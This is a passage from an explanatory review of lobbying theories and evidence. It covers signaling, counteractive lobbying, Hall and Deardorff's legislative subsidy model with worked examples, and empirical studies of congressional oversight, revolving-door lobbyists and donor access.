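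With a continuous range of levels, the company does worse. At a bias of 6, it spends 60 on average but saves only about 8 because the chair is better informed. The chair still benefits, but lobbying leaves everyone better off in far fewer cases than it informs officials.

The public shares the chair's gain from better information if she wants safe water at a sensible price. If she mainly wants to be re-elected, as in Hansen's argument, the information helps her find the popular position, which may not be a good one.

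Even her gain depends on demanding conditions, including that she knows the group's bias. If she mistakes a company with a bias of 6 for one with a bias of 3, she will believe a free report that she should ignore. Spending can mislead her in the same way. A cost of 30 deters a company with a bias of 6 from lying, but a company with a bias of 8 would pay it to gain 60 by lying. In some later models, she doesn't know the lobbyist's aims, and in others, groups must pay for access before they can say anything.

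The group's claims must also be costly to make or possible to check. Checking deters lies only if a company that is caught lying ends up worse off than if it had told the truth. Suppose the chair checks one report in five and sets the policy at 0 when she catches a lie. A company with a bias of 6 gains 20 from each lie she misses, and a lie she catches leaves it no worse off than an honest report. Because she misses four lies in five, she needs a penalty of more than 80 for each lie she catches to stop the company from lying. Refusing to see its lobbyist again might be enough if the company expects to need the chair often.

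An official with a trustworthy lobbyist may be tempted not to check the lobbyist's claims at all. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, modeled politicians who weigh the effort of gathering information against its value for re-election and would prefer to rely on lobbyists' knowledge without verifying it. A 1997 comment with the same title identified a plausible outcome that he had overlooked and concluded that lobbying does not always fully replace the official's own investigation.

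Finally, the chair does better when opposing groups speak. Suppose the towns that would have to buy the equipment want a policy 6 below the right level. If both sides can say anything without penalty, hearing from the towns as well does not help her much, because the company will always report a serious danger and the towns will always deny it. It helps more if both sides have evidence that they can hide but cannot fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this assumption as the main alternative to cheap talk in the theory of communication. The company will show its evidence when the danger is serious, and the towns will show theirs when it is slight, so the chair learns the truth either way, even though each side would hide evidence that hurt it.

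With only the company present, she has to interpret its silence about the contaminants. If she is sure the company studied them, she can infer that the results were bad for sales. Otherwise, she can't tell whether it is hiding bad results or has none.

The National Institute for Lobbying & Ethics, a trade association of American lobbyists, uses a similar argument to defend the profession. Bombardini and Trebbi quote its view that officials need information "from a broad range of interested parties". Officials often do not hear from such a range. De Figueiredo and Cameron cite a study of federal lobbying reports that found only one or two groups lobbying on each of more than half of the issues. They also cite a study of 13,000 Wisconsin bills, about 70 percent of which drew lobbying almost entirely from one side. Some of those bills may have had no real opponents. But a chair who hears only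 from the company cannot assume that the towns agree with it, because the towns may have no lobbyist.

### Lobbying friends to keep them

Groups direct much of their lobbying at people who already agree with them, which is odd if lobbying is persuasion. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that a group lobbies its friends because its opponents lobby them too. Suppose a senator supports the strict water standard, and the towns plan to show her what it would cost them. The company then has a reason to brief her as well, to answer the towns' figures. If the towns didn't lobby her, the company wouldn't need to spend money on lobbying her either.

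Austen-Smith and Wright's argument extended their earlier model of two groups competing for one legislator's vote. They tested it on lobbying over Supreme Court nominations, where groups on both sides try to win senators' votes. According to de Figueiredo and Richter, the evidence supported both parts of the theory. Groups lobbied marginal legislators to win them over and friendly ones to counteract the other side.

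Baumgartner and Leech (1996), in *The Multiple Ambiguities of Counteractive Lobbying*, criticized the study's theory, measurement and research design. One of their complaints was that researchers had used data from a single point in time to test theories about change over time. This is especially a problem for counteractive lobbying, a theory about who lobbied first. If both the company and the towns lobbied the senator, such data cannot show whether the company was responding to the towns, the towns were responding to the company, or both went to her because she chairs the committee. Austen-Smith and Wright defended their work in the same issue, in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996).

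Hall and Deardorff raised a different objection, which would hold even if the study had no flaws. Counteractive lobbying explains why a group would lobby an ally who might change her mind, but not why it would lobby one who won't. In Austen-Smith and Wright's model, both sides lobby a legislator most when she is equally likely to vote either way, and they leave her alone when her vote is nearly certain. The model therefore predicts that a group will lobby its weak allies no more than its weak enemies, and both less than the undecided. Hall and Deardorff read the evidence as showing almost the reverse, with groups concentrating on allies, lobbying the undecided infrequently and avoiding enemies.

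They also doubted that legislators need lobbyists to decide whether to vote yes or no. Members of Congress already get cues from colleagues, party whips, committee reports and the White House. They commission polls, read their mail and spend more time in their districts than in Washington. One more signal from a lobbyist would add little. A member who only has to decide how to vote would also have little use for the long policy analyses that lobbyists bring to her office.

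One reply is that a group may lobby a committed ally to reach other people. According to *Lobbying and Democracy*, more recent informational theories treat allies as intermediaries who pass on the group's information. A senator who already favors the strict standard could use the company's figures to persuade her colleagues, who may trust her more than they trust the company. This reply preserves the persuasion account, but it also means the company is helping the senator with her own work, as lobbyists do in the subsidy account.

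### Tests in the American states

Under costly signaling, the further a group's aims are from the legislature's, the more it has to spend to be believed. Researchers can test this without knowing who met whom. De Figueiredo and Cameron did so with records from state ethics commissions, which covered total lobbying spending in 38 states and included more than 50,000 annual observations of individual groups in 12 states. They could not compare the states directly because disclosure rules differ too much. Average reported spending was about $152,000 a year in Delaware and $161 million in California.

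Their main test used about 600 companies and unions that had lobbied in more than one state. They assumed that companies are closest to Republicans and unions to Democrats, and measured how each group's spending changed with party control of a state's government. When the government went from entirely friendly to entirely unfriendly, spending rose by 30 percent in one analysis and 73 percent in another. Both analyses controlled for lasting differences between groups and between states. The result held when they measured each group's ideology separately, and when they looked only at issues on which nearly all the lobbying came from one side, as the basic model assumes.

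The states also differ in how often they pass a budget. Some pass one every year. Others pass one every two years, and some of those allow few changes in between. A policy that lasts two years is worth twice as much as one that lasts a year, so the model predicts that groups in those states will spend twice as much in a budget year as groups in states with annual budgets. De Figueiredo and Cameron estimated that they spent 82 percent more. The margin of error runs from roughly 45 to 125 percent, so the estimate is consistent with doubling but also with a much smaller increase.

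By their count, the evidence supported nine of the model's ten predictions. The one failure is fairly serious. The model predicts that, in the year between budgets, groups will lobby more in states where the legislature can still change policy than in states where it mostly can't. The group-level estimates suggest the opposite. Compared with states that budget annually, spending was about 70 percent lower where changes were easy and about 27 percent lower where they were hard.

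A 2006 version of *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* also reported that more groups stopped lobbying as it became more expensive. This fits the upper limit in the water example, where a company with something true to say gives up once lobbying costs more than 220. But people tend to do less of almost anything when it becomes more expensive.

Other accounts could also explain some of these results. De Figueiredo and Cameron concede that groups may lobby more in budget years because the issues are more prominent, though they doubt that any rival theory would produce so many of their predictions at once. They note that lobbying spending follows the budget, while campaign contributions follow the election calendar. But a company buying favors would also pay more for one that lasted two years, and might have to offer more to officials who disliked what it wanted.

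The higher spending under unfriendly governments fits poorly with the simplest version of the subsidy account, in which groups should do most when their allies are in power and can use the help. But the records show only how much each group spent, not which legislators it lobbied. So a company that spends more under a hostile government may be trying to convince its opponents, or it may be doing extra work for allies who are now in the minority.

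## Lobbying as free help for allies, 2006 to 2008

The exchange and persuasion accounts both assume that a lobbyist wants to change what a legislator prefers. Hall and Deardorff dropped this assumption in their model of the subsidy account. *Explaining the Role of Interest Groups in United States Trade Policy* (Deardorff and Hall, 1997) contains an earlier version of the idea that dealt with trade.

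They accepted Bauer, Pool and Dexter's description of lobbyists as service bureaus, but they thought the service was how lobbyists got their influence.

### Why an ally needs help

The theory rests on five assumptions about Congress. A legislator who wants to affect policy must do work such as drafting amendments, negotiating or lining up colleagues, and only voting takes little effort. She and her staff have limited time, knowledge and labor. She wants progress on several issues at once. She cares about some of them more than others, because of her own convictions or her constituents' interests. Lobbyists are specialists who know a few issues far better than she can and have more time for them.

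These assumptions are uncontroversial, but together they imply that a committee chair who sincerely wants a strict drinking-water standard may do little about it because she runs out of time.

Lobbyists can offer her three kinds of help. The first is policy analysis, such as the water company's cost estimates, in a form her staff can use at once. In a 1960 book, Donald Matthews quoted a senator who said lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading. The second is political intelligence, or knowledge of the legislature itself. A lobbyist may know how many votes an amendment has, what its opponents plan to do, and which procedure gives it the best chance. This knowledge is especially useful to party leaders, committee leaders and the sponsors of bills. The third is labor, such as writing speeches and drafting amendments.

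Hall and Deardorff leave information about voters off this list. If a lobbyist tells the chair that her constituents are worried about lead in their pipes, she may come to want the bill more. The theory covers only help that, in economists' terms, changes her budget and not her preferences.

The problems with the other two accounts then mostly disappear. Nobody has to enforce a bargain, because the chair is doing what she already wanted to do. The lobbyist has little reason to mislead her, since bad advice would damage a cause they share. Hall and Deardorff also cite David Whiteman's 1995 finding that congressional offices often ask like-minded lobbyists for help. They add that lobbyists sometimes feel pressure from legislators to produce.

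The point about honesty depends on how closely the two sides agree. The water company and the chair may both want a bill, but in the earlier examples the company wanted a stricter standard than she did, so it still has a reason to exaggerate, even to an ally. Hall and Deardorff concede that misleading advice could become a problem again when allies share a goal but differ over the specific policy, and they leave that case to later work.

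### A legislator with 100 hours

The appendix to their article turns the theory into a consumer's problem, with hours in place of money. *A* is the legislator's progress on the lobbyist's issue, and *O* is her progress on all her other issues. Progress can mean improving a policy, making a good change more likely or delaying a bad one. She tries to get the highest value of

*U* = (*O*^ρ + (*wA*)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

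where *w* is the weight she puts on the lobbyist's issue. The exponent ρ, which is always below 1, reflects how willing she is to trade progress on one issue for progress on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses the same thing more conveniently. A legislator with a high σ readily drops other work when the lobbyist's issue becomes easier to advance. If σ is close to zero, she wants to keep the two in nearly fixed proportions.

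An hour of her time on other issues produces one unit of *O*. An hour of work on the lobbyist's issue produces *r* units of *A*, whether she or the lobbyist does the work.

Suppose she has 100 hours, with *r* = 1 and σ = 2. Her utility is (√*O* + √(*wA*))², which is highest when *A* is *w* times *O*. An ally with *w* = 1 therefore spends 50 hours on the water bill and 50 on everything else. A strong ally with *w* = 4 spends 80 hours on the bill, and a weak ally with *w* = 0.25 spends 20.

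A lobbyist who gives a fixed amount of help, whatever the legislator does, is making a simple grant. He might hand her material for a speech she had already decided to give. If he puts 20 hours into the water bill, she can act as if she had 120 hours, and she divides them in the same proportions as before. The ally with *w* = 1 ends up with 60 units of progress on each side. The bill gains only 10 hours from the lobbyist's 20, because she takes 10 of her own hours out of it.

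The strong ally takes out only 4 hours, so the grant adds 16 to *A*, while the weak ally takes out 16, so the same grant adds only 4. In general, an hour of this help produces more for the lobbyist when the legislator would have spent more of her time on his issue anyway.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the help grows with the legislator's own effort. A lobbyist can write an amendment, but only a legislator can offer it, and her staff have to work with him on the details. If he works half an hour for every hour she spends on the water bill, each of her hours on it produces 1.5 units of progress. She therefore moves 10 hours from her other issues and spends 60 on the bill, and he adds 30. Progress on the bill (*A*) rises from 50 to 90, and progress on her other issues (*O*) falls from 50 to 40.

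If he had given her those 30 hours as a simple grant, both *A* and *O* would have risen to 65. She would have preferred that, because her utility is 260 with the simple grant, 250 with the matching grant and 200 without help. She accepts the match because it is better than working alone, but its terms favor the lobbyist. She has no say over those terms in this model. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, a later paper by Ellis and Groll, allows policymakers to induce subsidies strategically.

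The table compares the three allies, with some figures rounded.

| Weight on the lobbyist's issue (*w*) | *A* and *O* without help | *A* and *O* after a simple grant of 20 hours | *A* and *O* after a match of half an hour per hour | Lobbyist's hours in the match | Gain in *A* per hour of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 and 80 | 24 and 96 | 41 and 73 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 60 | 90 and 40 | 30 | 1.3 |
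| 4 | 80 and 20 | 96 and 24 | 129 and 14 | 43 | 1.1 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with Hall and Deardorff's prediction that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most. They derive that prediction from the simple grant. With a matching grant and σ = 2, an hour of the lobbyist's time achieves more with a weak ally, because the weak ally has more other work to give up. Their formulas give this result whenever σ is above 1 and the allies are equally productive. A matching grant also reduces other work only when σ is above 1. So if lobbying is a matching grant, help that crowds out work on other issues will not achieve the most with the strongest allies.

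The prediction may still describe where lobbyists spend their time. If a lobbyist offers every ally the same match, the strong ally uses 43 of the lobbyist's hours and the weak ally uses 14. A researcher counting the lobbyist's meetings would see him concentrating on strong allies, even though a lobbyist with few hours might do better with weak ones.

A legislator's role also affects how much she can do with the help. A committee chair has more professional staff than an ordinary member and more control over the agenda, so her *r* might be 2. With *w* = 1, she would spend about 67 hours on the water bill without any help, and a simple grant of 20 hours would add about 27 to *A*, compared with 10 for an ordinary member who cares about the bill just as much.

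### What the theory predicts

Hall and Deardorff derive 11 hypotheses, several of them about whom lobbyists will approach. They predict that lobbyists will lobby allies, above all the strongest and most productive ones. Lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help, and they will not lobby enemies, because lobbying can't weaken an enemy's office.

Another hypothesis is that allies who receive this help will participate more, with the largest increases among the strongest allies and the most productive ones. A further hypothesis is that lobbying uncommitted legislators or enemies will not make them participate more, because the group tailors its research and drafting to its own side of the issue.

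The last few predictions concern public interest groups. Legislators will give access to groups that share their views, even those without a PAC, and help from these groups should also make allied legislators more active. Public interest groups may even have an advantage in supplying research, since they often have a reputation for accuracy and their reports tend to get better press coverage than those of companies with money at stake.

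Unlike Austen-Smith and Wright's theory, the subsidy account implies that opposing groups rarely lobby the same legislators, and that each side chooses whom to help without much regard to what the other does.

The accounts also differ over where to look for lobbying's effects. An ally votes the same way with or without help, so a study of roll-call votes would find that lobbying her made no difference. A researcher would have to look at what she does before the vote, in committee or in negotiations.

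Campaign contributions play a smaller part in this theory. Hall and Deardorff suspect that contributions have little direct effect on legislators' effort after accounting for lobbying. A donation of a few hundred dollars might show a legislator that a group shares her goals. It might also lead her to return the lobbyist's call. He could then offer help with something she cares about, and she may feel that the conversation was useful to her.

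### When lobbyists try to change minds

The theory does not say that all lobbying is free help. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to use exchange or persuasion when three conditions hold together:

- the legislator has only a weak preference;
- a public vote is likely to decide the matter;
- the result of that vote is in doubt.

Hall and Deardorff think the three conditions are seldom met together, because most legislators have positions on most issues that are hard to change, and much of a bill's content is settled in committee or in private. A fight over the last few votes on a major bill does meet all three, and such fights get most of the attention from reporters and scholars.

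Even when they do, the lobbyist may leave the persuading to his allies. He can tell the chair which of her colleagues are wavering and what worries them, and she can speak to them. A colleague who changes his vote may never have met the lobbyist. Researchers who compare votes with lobbying contacts would miss this influence and underestimate how much lobbying matters.

Grassroots campaigns are another exception, because they can change the weight a legislator puts on an issue. Hall and Deardorff imagine a campaign by the American Lung Association that makes parents more concerned about how air pollution affects children with asthma. A legislator who strongly favors clean air would work harder for it. An opponent might keep voting against it but become less active, so that voters would find it harder to blame him. Someone near the middle might switch sides.

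The subsidy account also becomes hard to distinguish from exchange if a payment can change how an ally acts on the weight *w*. Foster objected that a group may have to buy an ally's time, which in the model would mean paying her to act as if her *w* were higher. Suppose a payment raises her *w* from 1 to 1.5. She then spends 60 hours on the water bill and 40 on everything else, the same split as under the matching grant. An outsider who saw only her diary could not tell whether the lobbyist had paid her or helped her.

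### Harm without a corrupt legislator

Hall and Deardorff begin their discussion of ethics with a defense of lobbying. Members of Congress don't have time to represent all their constituents on every issue, so some people get less attention than they should. Lobbyists improve representation by giving members more resources. Public interest groups can provide this help as well as companies can.

The trouble is that research, drafting and professional lobbyists are expensive, so the help goes mainly to causes whose supporters can pay for it.

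Other causes might still benefit if the water company's help left the chair with more time for them, but that depends on the kind of help. In the example, the simple grant raised her progress on other issues from 50 to 60, so some of the company's effort helped causes with no lobbyist. The matching grant reduced it from 50 to 40. Hall and Deardorff treat the effect on other causes as an empirical question, and they see an ethical question as depending on the answer.

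A matching grant displaces other work only when σ is above 1. With σ = 1, the company's offer would leave *O* at 50. With σ = 0.5, *O* would rise to about 55, because the chair would use part of the help to free some time for other issues. One would expect σ to be high for a legislator who mainly wants to get something done, on whatever issue, and low for one who feels she owes every issue some attention. Hall and Deardorff do not estimate σ, so their article does not establish how much displacement happens.

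They object to the inequality even if other issues gain a little. They argue that in a democracy, unequal private wealth should not lead to unequal political representation. When the simple grant gives the water bill 10 more units of progress, schools, roads and everything else share the other 10, so the chair's effort still favors the group that could afford a lobbyist.

This harm is unusual because no legislator needs to do anything wrong. As Hall and Deardorff put it, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." They contrast it with an opposing lobbyist who comes to a member's office with a check and suggests that she take a position she doesn't hold. If she does what he asks, she fails an ethical test. A member who accepts help with a bill she already supports faces no such test and will probably just be grateful.

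A member of Congress is also unlikely to know who loses out when her office works with a lobbyist. When her assistant stops what he is doing to work with the lobbyist, some task far down the list will not get done. Neither of them knows which task, or whether they would have got to it anyway. Hall and Deardorff suggest that this may be why voters and members of Congress have such different ideas about corruption. A member who says that lobbyists simply provide her with information may well be sincere, but other people still miss out on her help.

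### Helping Congress oversee a regulator

Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, applied the theory to legislators who oversee a federal agency. Congress can't follow everything agencies do. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways it copes, which they called "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Police patrols are regular audits of an agency's decisions. Fire alarms are procedures, such as public comment periods, that let affected groups watch an agency and complain to Congress if it harms them.

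An alarm has no effect unless a legislator responds to it. Responding takes effort because she has to challenge specialists on their own subject, and voters may never notice if she succeeds. Hall and Miler argued that the groups that raise the alarm also do much of the work needed to respond.

They studied a proposal the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in late 1996 to set stricter limits on smog and soot. Health and environmental groups supported it. Industries such as steel, mining and utilities opposed it, and reports at the time put their lobbying spending at more than $40 million. The dispute depended on difficult science that should have left many legislators unsure what to think, so it was a reasonable place to look for persuasion as well as help.

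Hall and Miler studied the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw clean air standards. They counted each member's substantive comments for and against the proposal in letters to the EPA and in five hearings. Opposing comments ranged from 0 to 40 per member and supporting comments from 0 to 22. Such comments matter to an agency because a member who makes the effort to criticize it in detail may be willing to cause it more trouble later.

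Hall and Miler measured lobbying by interviewing 15 of the main lobbyists, nine from industry and six from the health and environmental side. Each lobbyist went through a list of the committee's members and estimated how often he or she had spoken to each member or their staff. To identify allies, they obtained private files in which the health and environmental coalition had rated every member. The coalition made these ratings more than a month before the lobbying began, so they could not reflect that campaign, though they might reflect lobbying in earlier years, as Foster would point out.

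Both sides concentrated on their allies. The health and environmental lobbyists had more than twice as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and over four times as many as with opponents. For industry, the figures were more than three times and almost six times. How often industry contacted a member had no clear relation to how often the other side did, which is hard to reconcile with counteractive lobbying.

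Allies who had more contact with lobbyists made more comments. Hall and Miler estimated that a supporter of the rule on one of the two relevant subcommittees would make about one comment in its favor if she had no contact with the health and environmental lobbyists, and almost four if she had 30 contacts. For an industry ally, the estimate rose from 2.5 comments to about four with 30 contacts and about 12.5 with 80.

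So the public interest groups got at least as much out of 30 contacts as industry did. But industry made about twice as many contacts overall. It contacted nine members 30 or more times each, while the public interest groups contacted only one member more than 30 times.

Lobbying uncommitted members and opponents had no significant effect. Hall and Miler also did not find that contributions bought effort. Industry PACs had given some members as much as $153,000 in the previous election cycle, and more than half of the committee had received at least $30,000. Once Hall and Miler accounted for lobbying contacts, industry allies who had received more money were no more active against the rule, and members who opposed industry's position were no quieter if they had received industry money. This is some evidence that lobbyists were helping allies rather than paying them to change their priorities.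 It does not rule out other rewards, such as the prospect of a later job.

In the interviews, lobbyists said they put together data, made research understandable and drafted questions for hearings. One said that many congressional staff were just out of college and did not know the issue, and that his coalition got "panic calls" from them right before hearings because the members of Congress they worked for needed questions to ask.

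Those calls fit the theory well, but they make the estimates harder to interpret. A member who plans to say a lot at a hearing has more reason to call a lobbyist, so some contacts may result from her activity rather than cause it. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign that it had biased their results. However, their tests relied partly on members' party and on how often members had been mentioned in earlier news articles about clean air. Either could affect how much a member says at a hearing regardless of lobbying.

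They also reported that industry lobbying had larger effects on committee leaders, as the theory predicts. Going from 0 to 20 contacts made three times as much difference for the two subcommittee chairs as for an ordinary subcommittee member. But the main part of their statistical model assumes that each additional contact raises a member's expected comments by a fixed percentage, so it tends to show a larger effect for members who comment more to begin with, as leaders do. The same assumption helps explain why the estimated effect grows so quickly between 30 and 80 contacts.

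Hall and Miler call their research exploratory. It covers one committee and one unusually prominent rule, and it depends on lobbyists' memories of their own calls. Not all of the lobbying was help for allies. Lobbyists on both sides said they had also tried to persuade weakly committed members to sign letters. An earlier draft, Hall and Miler (2001), *Lobbying for the Public Interest*, describes health groups warning members who opposed the rule that voters might hear they had sacrificed children's health to help polluters. These warnings may have made opponents less active, but the effect was not statistically significant.

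A count of comments also doesn't show whether the agency listened. President Clinton approved the new standards in 1997 despite industry's advantage in lobbying, and the Supreme Court later rejected industry's challenge. But the 2001 draft also reports that within a few months the White House and the EPA made significant, less publicized concessions to industry on how they would implement the standards.

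Political scientists generally think it is good for democracy when elected officials control agencies. Hall and Miler are less sure of this when the officials depend on lobbyists to do it. Legislators may then look hardest at the agency decisions that matter to groups with money, even if lobbying never changes a vote.

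## Studies that tried to tell the accounts apart, 2009 to 2021

Hall and Miler asked 15 lobbyists whom they had contacted on one committee. Nobody can do that for the whole industry, and federal lobbying reports do not name the legislators contacted. Researchers therefore looked for other evidence that might distinguish the two accounts, such as what happens to a lobbyist's income when a senator he knows leaves office.

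### When a lobbyist's senator leaves

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. If clients hire a former aide for what he knows about taxes or health care, his income should not depend on whether his old boss still holds office. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested this by comparing former Senate aides whose senator had left office with those whose senator had stayed. Lobbyists who lost their senator brought in 24 percent less revenue, and the drop was immediate and lasting. An earlier column by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2010) put the loss at 20 percent, or $177,000 a year.

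According to Bombardini and Trebbi, the loss was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee such as Finance or Appropriations, and statistically insignificant when she had not. It was also insignificant for former House aides.

This design assumes that a senator's departure is unrelated to how her former aides' businesses are doing. Bombardini and Trebbi call that a strong assumption, because senators may retire when their party is losing ground, and the party's lobbyists could lose clients for the same reason. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early draft of the study, which partly answers this objection by reporting that revenue also fell sharply in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

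Clients evidently pay for the connection, but the study can't show what they get from it. The senator may do favors for her former aide. She may trust his figures more than a stranger's. Or he may know which bills she cares about and how her office works, which would make him unusually good at helping her. In all three cases, his value to clients would fall when she left. He kept about three-quarters of his revenue after she left, which must have come from other contacts or from what he knew.

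### Following the politician or the subject

Suppose a lobbyist works on health care and knows a House member whose committee covers it. The member then moves to a committee that covers defense. If the lobbyist is selling health expertise, he should stay with health care and deal with whoever replaces her, but if he is selling access to her, he should start working on defense.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, looked for this pattern in lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. The reports don't show who knows whom, so the researchers counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had personally given money to her campaign. The median gift was $500.

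Using lobbyists' personal campaign gifts to measure their connections is awkward, because campaign money is also the usual payment in the exchange account. Bertrand and colleagues argue that these gifts mostly reflect existing relationships. They found no consistent sign that lobbyists gave more to politicians who held better committee posts or faced close races. They also checked the measure against documented relationships. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, 39 percent had given to the relative's campaign. The measure identified about 40 percent of the pairs of former aides and bosses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had studied, so it misses many real connections.

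Lobbyists did follow politicians. After a politician changed committees, she and a randomly chosen lobbyist had an average of 0.16 new subjects in common. That number was 17 to 77 percent higher if the lobbyist had donated to the politician before the move. The 77 percent estimate doesn't account for lasting differences between individuals, so a lobbyist who gives to many politicians and works on many subjects would inflate it. The estimates that account for such differences among both lobbyists and politicians range from 17 to 35 percent.

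Lobbyists without a specialty were more likely to follow politicians, although the difference shrank in the strictest analysis. Lobbyists who belonged to one party did not follow politicians from the other.

When Bertrand and colleagues used past employment to identify connections, former aides and their old bosses were not significantly more likely than other pairs to work on the same subjects. This result fits poorly with the 24 percent revenue loss in the study of Senate aides. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that some of these relationships may have lapsed, but a lobbyist should not lose that much revenue over a lapsed relationship. Their other suggestion, that lobbyists have several important connections besides their old boss, is easier to reconcile with the loss.

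The pattern may also be specific to Congress. Bombardini and Trebbi cite an unpublished Canadian study by Hickey (2014), which found that only 6 percent of lobbyists tended to follow ministers to new posts. They suggest that a connection to one minister is worth less in a parliamentary system because parties matter more.

These results count against the idea that lobbyists are simply experts for hire. They are less of a problem for the subsidy account, because some of the help it describes is still useful when a politician moves to a different issue. A lobbyist who knows how a politician's office works and who the politician's friends are can help with defense as well as health care, if someone else supplies the analysis.

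### Experts from the other party

Bertrand and colleagues also designed a test of whether lobbyists provide information. It relies on a cheap-talk model by Krishna and Morgan (2001), in which an official can learn more from two lobbyists with opposite biases than from one, because each limits how far the other can exaggerate. A politician who wants information should therefore be more willing to deal with the other party's lobbyists when those lobbyists are experts.

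They classed a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of his work each year, measured in dollars, was on the same subject. About one lobbyist in four qualified. Among lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of specialists came from the other party, compared with 17 percent of nonspecialists. The gap was 15 percentage points for Democratic politicians and 5 for Republican ones.

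In their view, a pure exchange of favors does not clearly explain this gap, but it could. A specialist in farm policy cannot follow the legislators he knows to another committee, so he has to deal with whoever controls farm policy, and he may have to pay to do so. The gap would then reflect purchases, because connections are measured by campaign gifts. Gifts were not linked to better committee posts, which counts against this reading, but that result covers lobbyists in general, not specialists.

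The subsidy account can also explain the gap, because belonging to the same party is different from being an ally on an issue. A Democratic lobbyist for dairy farmers and a Republican from a dairy district want the same milk policy. The narrower a lobbyist's subject, the more often his allies on it will come from the other party.

Even if the test does detect persuasion, it does so in only a small part of the industry. Of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, 7.6 percent were specialists from the other party and 59.1 percent were nonspecialists from her own.

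### What clients pay for

Lobbying reports include the fee, so Bertrand and colleagues could estimate what connections and expertise are worth. At outside firms, whose average report was for $63,200, clients paid 3 to 5 percent more if the team included a specialist in one of the subjects it worked on, and 8 to 10 percent more if it included someone connected to a politician who dealt with one of those subjects. The premium for connections comes to between $5,000 and $6,300 per report, or more than $116,000 a year for a lobbyist with a typical workload.

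They then took lobbyists who had been active for at least six years and estimated how much each one added to the fees of the teams they joined. Lobbyists with many connections still earned more, but specialists did not.

The timing of the premiums supports the same conclusion. Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones while Republicans held Congress and the White House. But when lobbying on a subject increased, its specialists did not earn more, and nonspecialists moved into it instead.

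Bertrand and colleagues conclude that connections are scarcer than expertise. Expertise may still be essential, because prices reflect scarcity, and even essential things can be cheap if many people can supply them. Much of the expertise in lobbying would also be missing from their data. If the water company's engineers write an analysis and a well-connected lobbyist delivers it, his fee will include a premium for his connections even if the chair only wanted the analysis, and the data would not include the engineers' salaries.

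They doubt that clients would pay such high fees for a messenger, and suggest that a connected lobbyist adds credibility or political judgment. They quote a 2006 speech by John Boehner, a Republican congressman who later became Speaker of the House. He said that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them, and that members could not tell the honest ones from the rest without long-standing personal relationships. If he was right, persuasion itself depends on connections, so the higher fees for connected lobbyists are not evidence against persuasion.

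Another study supports this view of the lobbyist as someone who vouches for his clients. Lobbyists for foreign interests must report which members of Congress they contact, under a stricter law than the one for domestic lobbying. Hirsch, Kang, Montagnes and You (2019), reviewed by Bombardini and Trebbi, used these reports to study 219 lobbyists. A lobbyist was more likely to contact members who shared his ideology. But among the members he contacted, he brought fewer clients to those who were ideologically close to him or had a previous connection with him.

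If a lobbyist were simply selling access, we would expect him to bring more clients to the politicians he knows best. To explain why he doesn't, Hirsch and colleagues suppose that he turns away clients with weak cases to protect his standing with those politicians. A strong case here means one that suits the politician. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that lobbyists may be selecting what will help her win re-election, which is not always what will help the public.

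### Support given as a gift

*The Relationship Market* (McKinley and Groll, 2015) describes how lobbyists build these relationships, drawing on an eleven-month field study of federal lobbyists by McKinley and Richland. The lobbyists started many days by emailing congressional staff news about their district, often unrelated to any client. They asked for a formal meeting only when they had a specific request, because taking up an office's time without one would have seemed disrespectful.

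The lobbyists also gave electoral support, such as campaign contributions and volunteers; legislative support, such as policy reports, draft text and help finding cosponsors; and personal support, such as telling a staffer whose boss had lost an election which offices were hiring. They took care to present all of it as gifts between friends and allies. They asked for nothing in return, because an open bargain would have harmed the relationship.

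A bargain was occasionally visible. In one case, at a hearing, a lawmaker asked a question that a lobbyist had requested, and afterward reminded the lobbyist of an upcoming fundraiser.

This makes it hard to classify lobbying by what lobbyists give lawmakers. Draft text is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's theory, and a contribution is a payment in the exchange account. But these lobbyists gave both in the hope that a lawmaker who felt she had a relationship with them would want to return the help. A researcher would have to know whether she would have acted differently without the gift, and eleven months of watching lobbyists does not show that.

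### Donors' meetings and a health bill's amendments

An experiment can at least show how money affects access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members who lived in their districts and had donated to political campaigns. The organization randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

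Chance decided which offices knew, so the knowledge must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of donors with non-donors, who differ in many other ways. But the experiment measured meetings, not policy, and a meeting alone is not an official act under *McDonnell*. It also involved one organization's members rather than professional lobbyists.

The offices' motives are also uncertain. They may have hoped for a contribution, as the exchange account predicts, or they may have taken past donations as a sign of shared goals, which Hall and Deardorff think is why a small donation gets a lobbyist's call returned.

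Amy McKay studied the 564 amendments that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009 for the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, on Schneier on Security, summarizes her findings. Senators turned some lobbyists' comments directly into amendments, including provisions on health-care research and vaccine services. McKay calls these small provisions for narrow interests "microlegislation". Amendments were more likely to pass when the groups behind them had contributed to senators on the committee.

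Schneier on Security describes the contributions as increasing the amendments' chances of passing. The data can show only that contributions and passage were correlated, because groups did not contribute at random. If groups gave to senators who already agreed with them, those senators might have passed the same amendments without the money.

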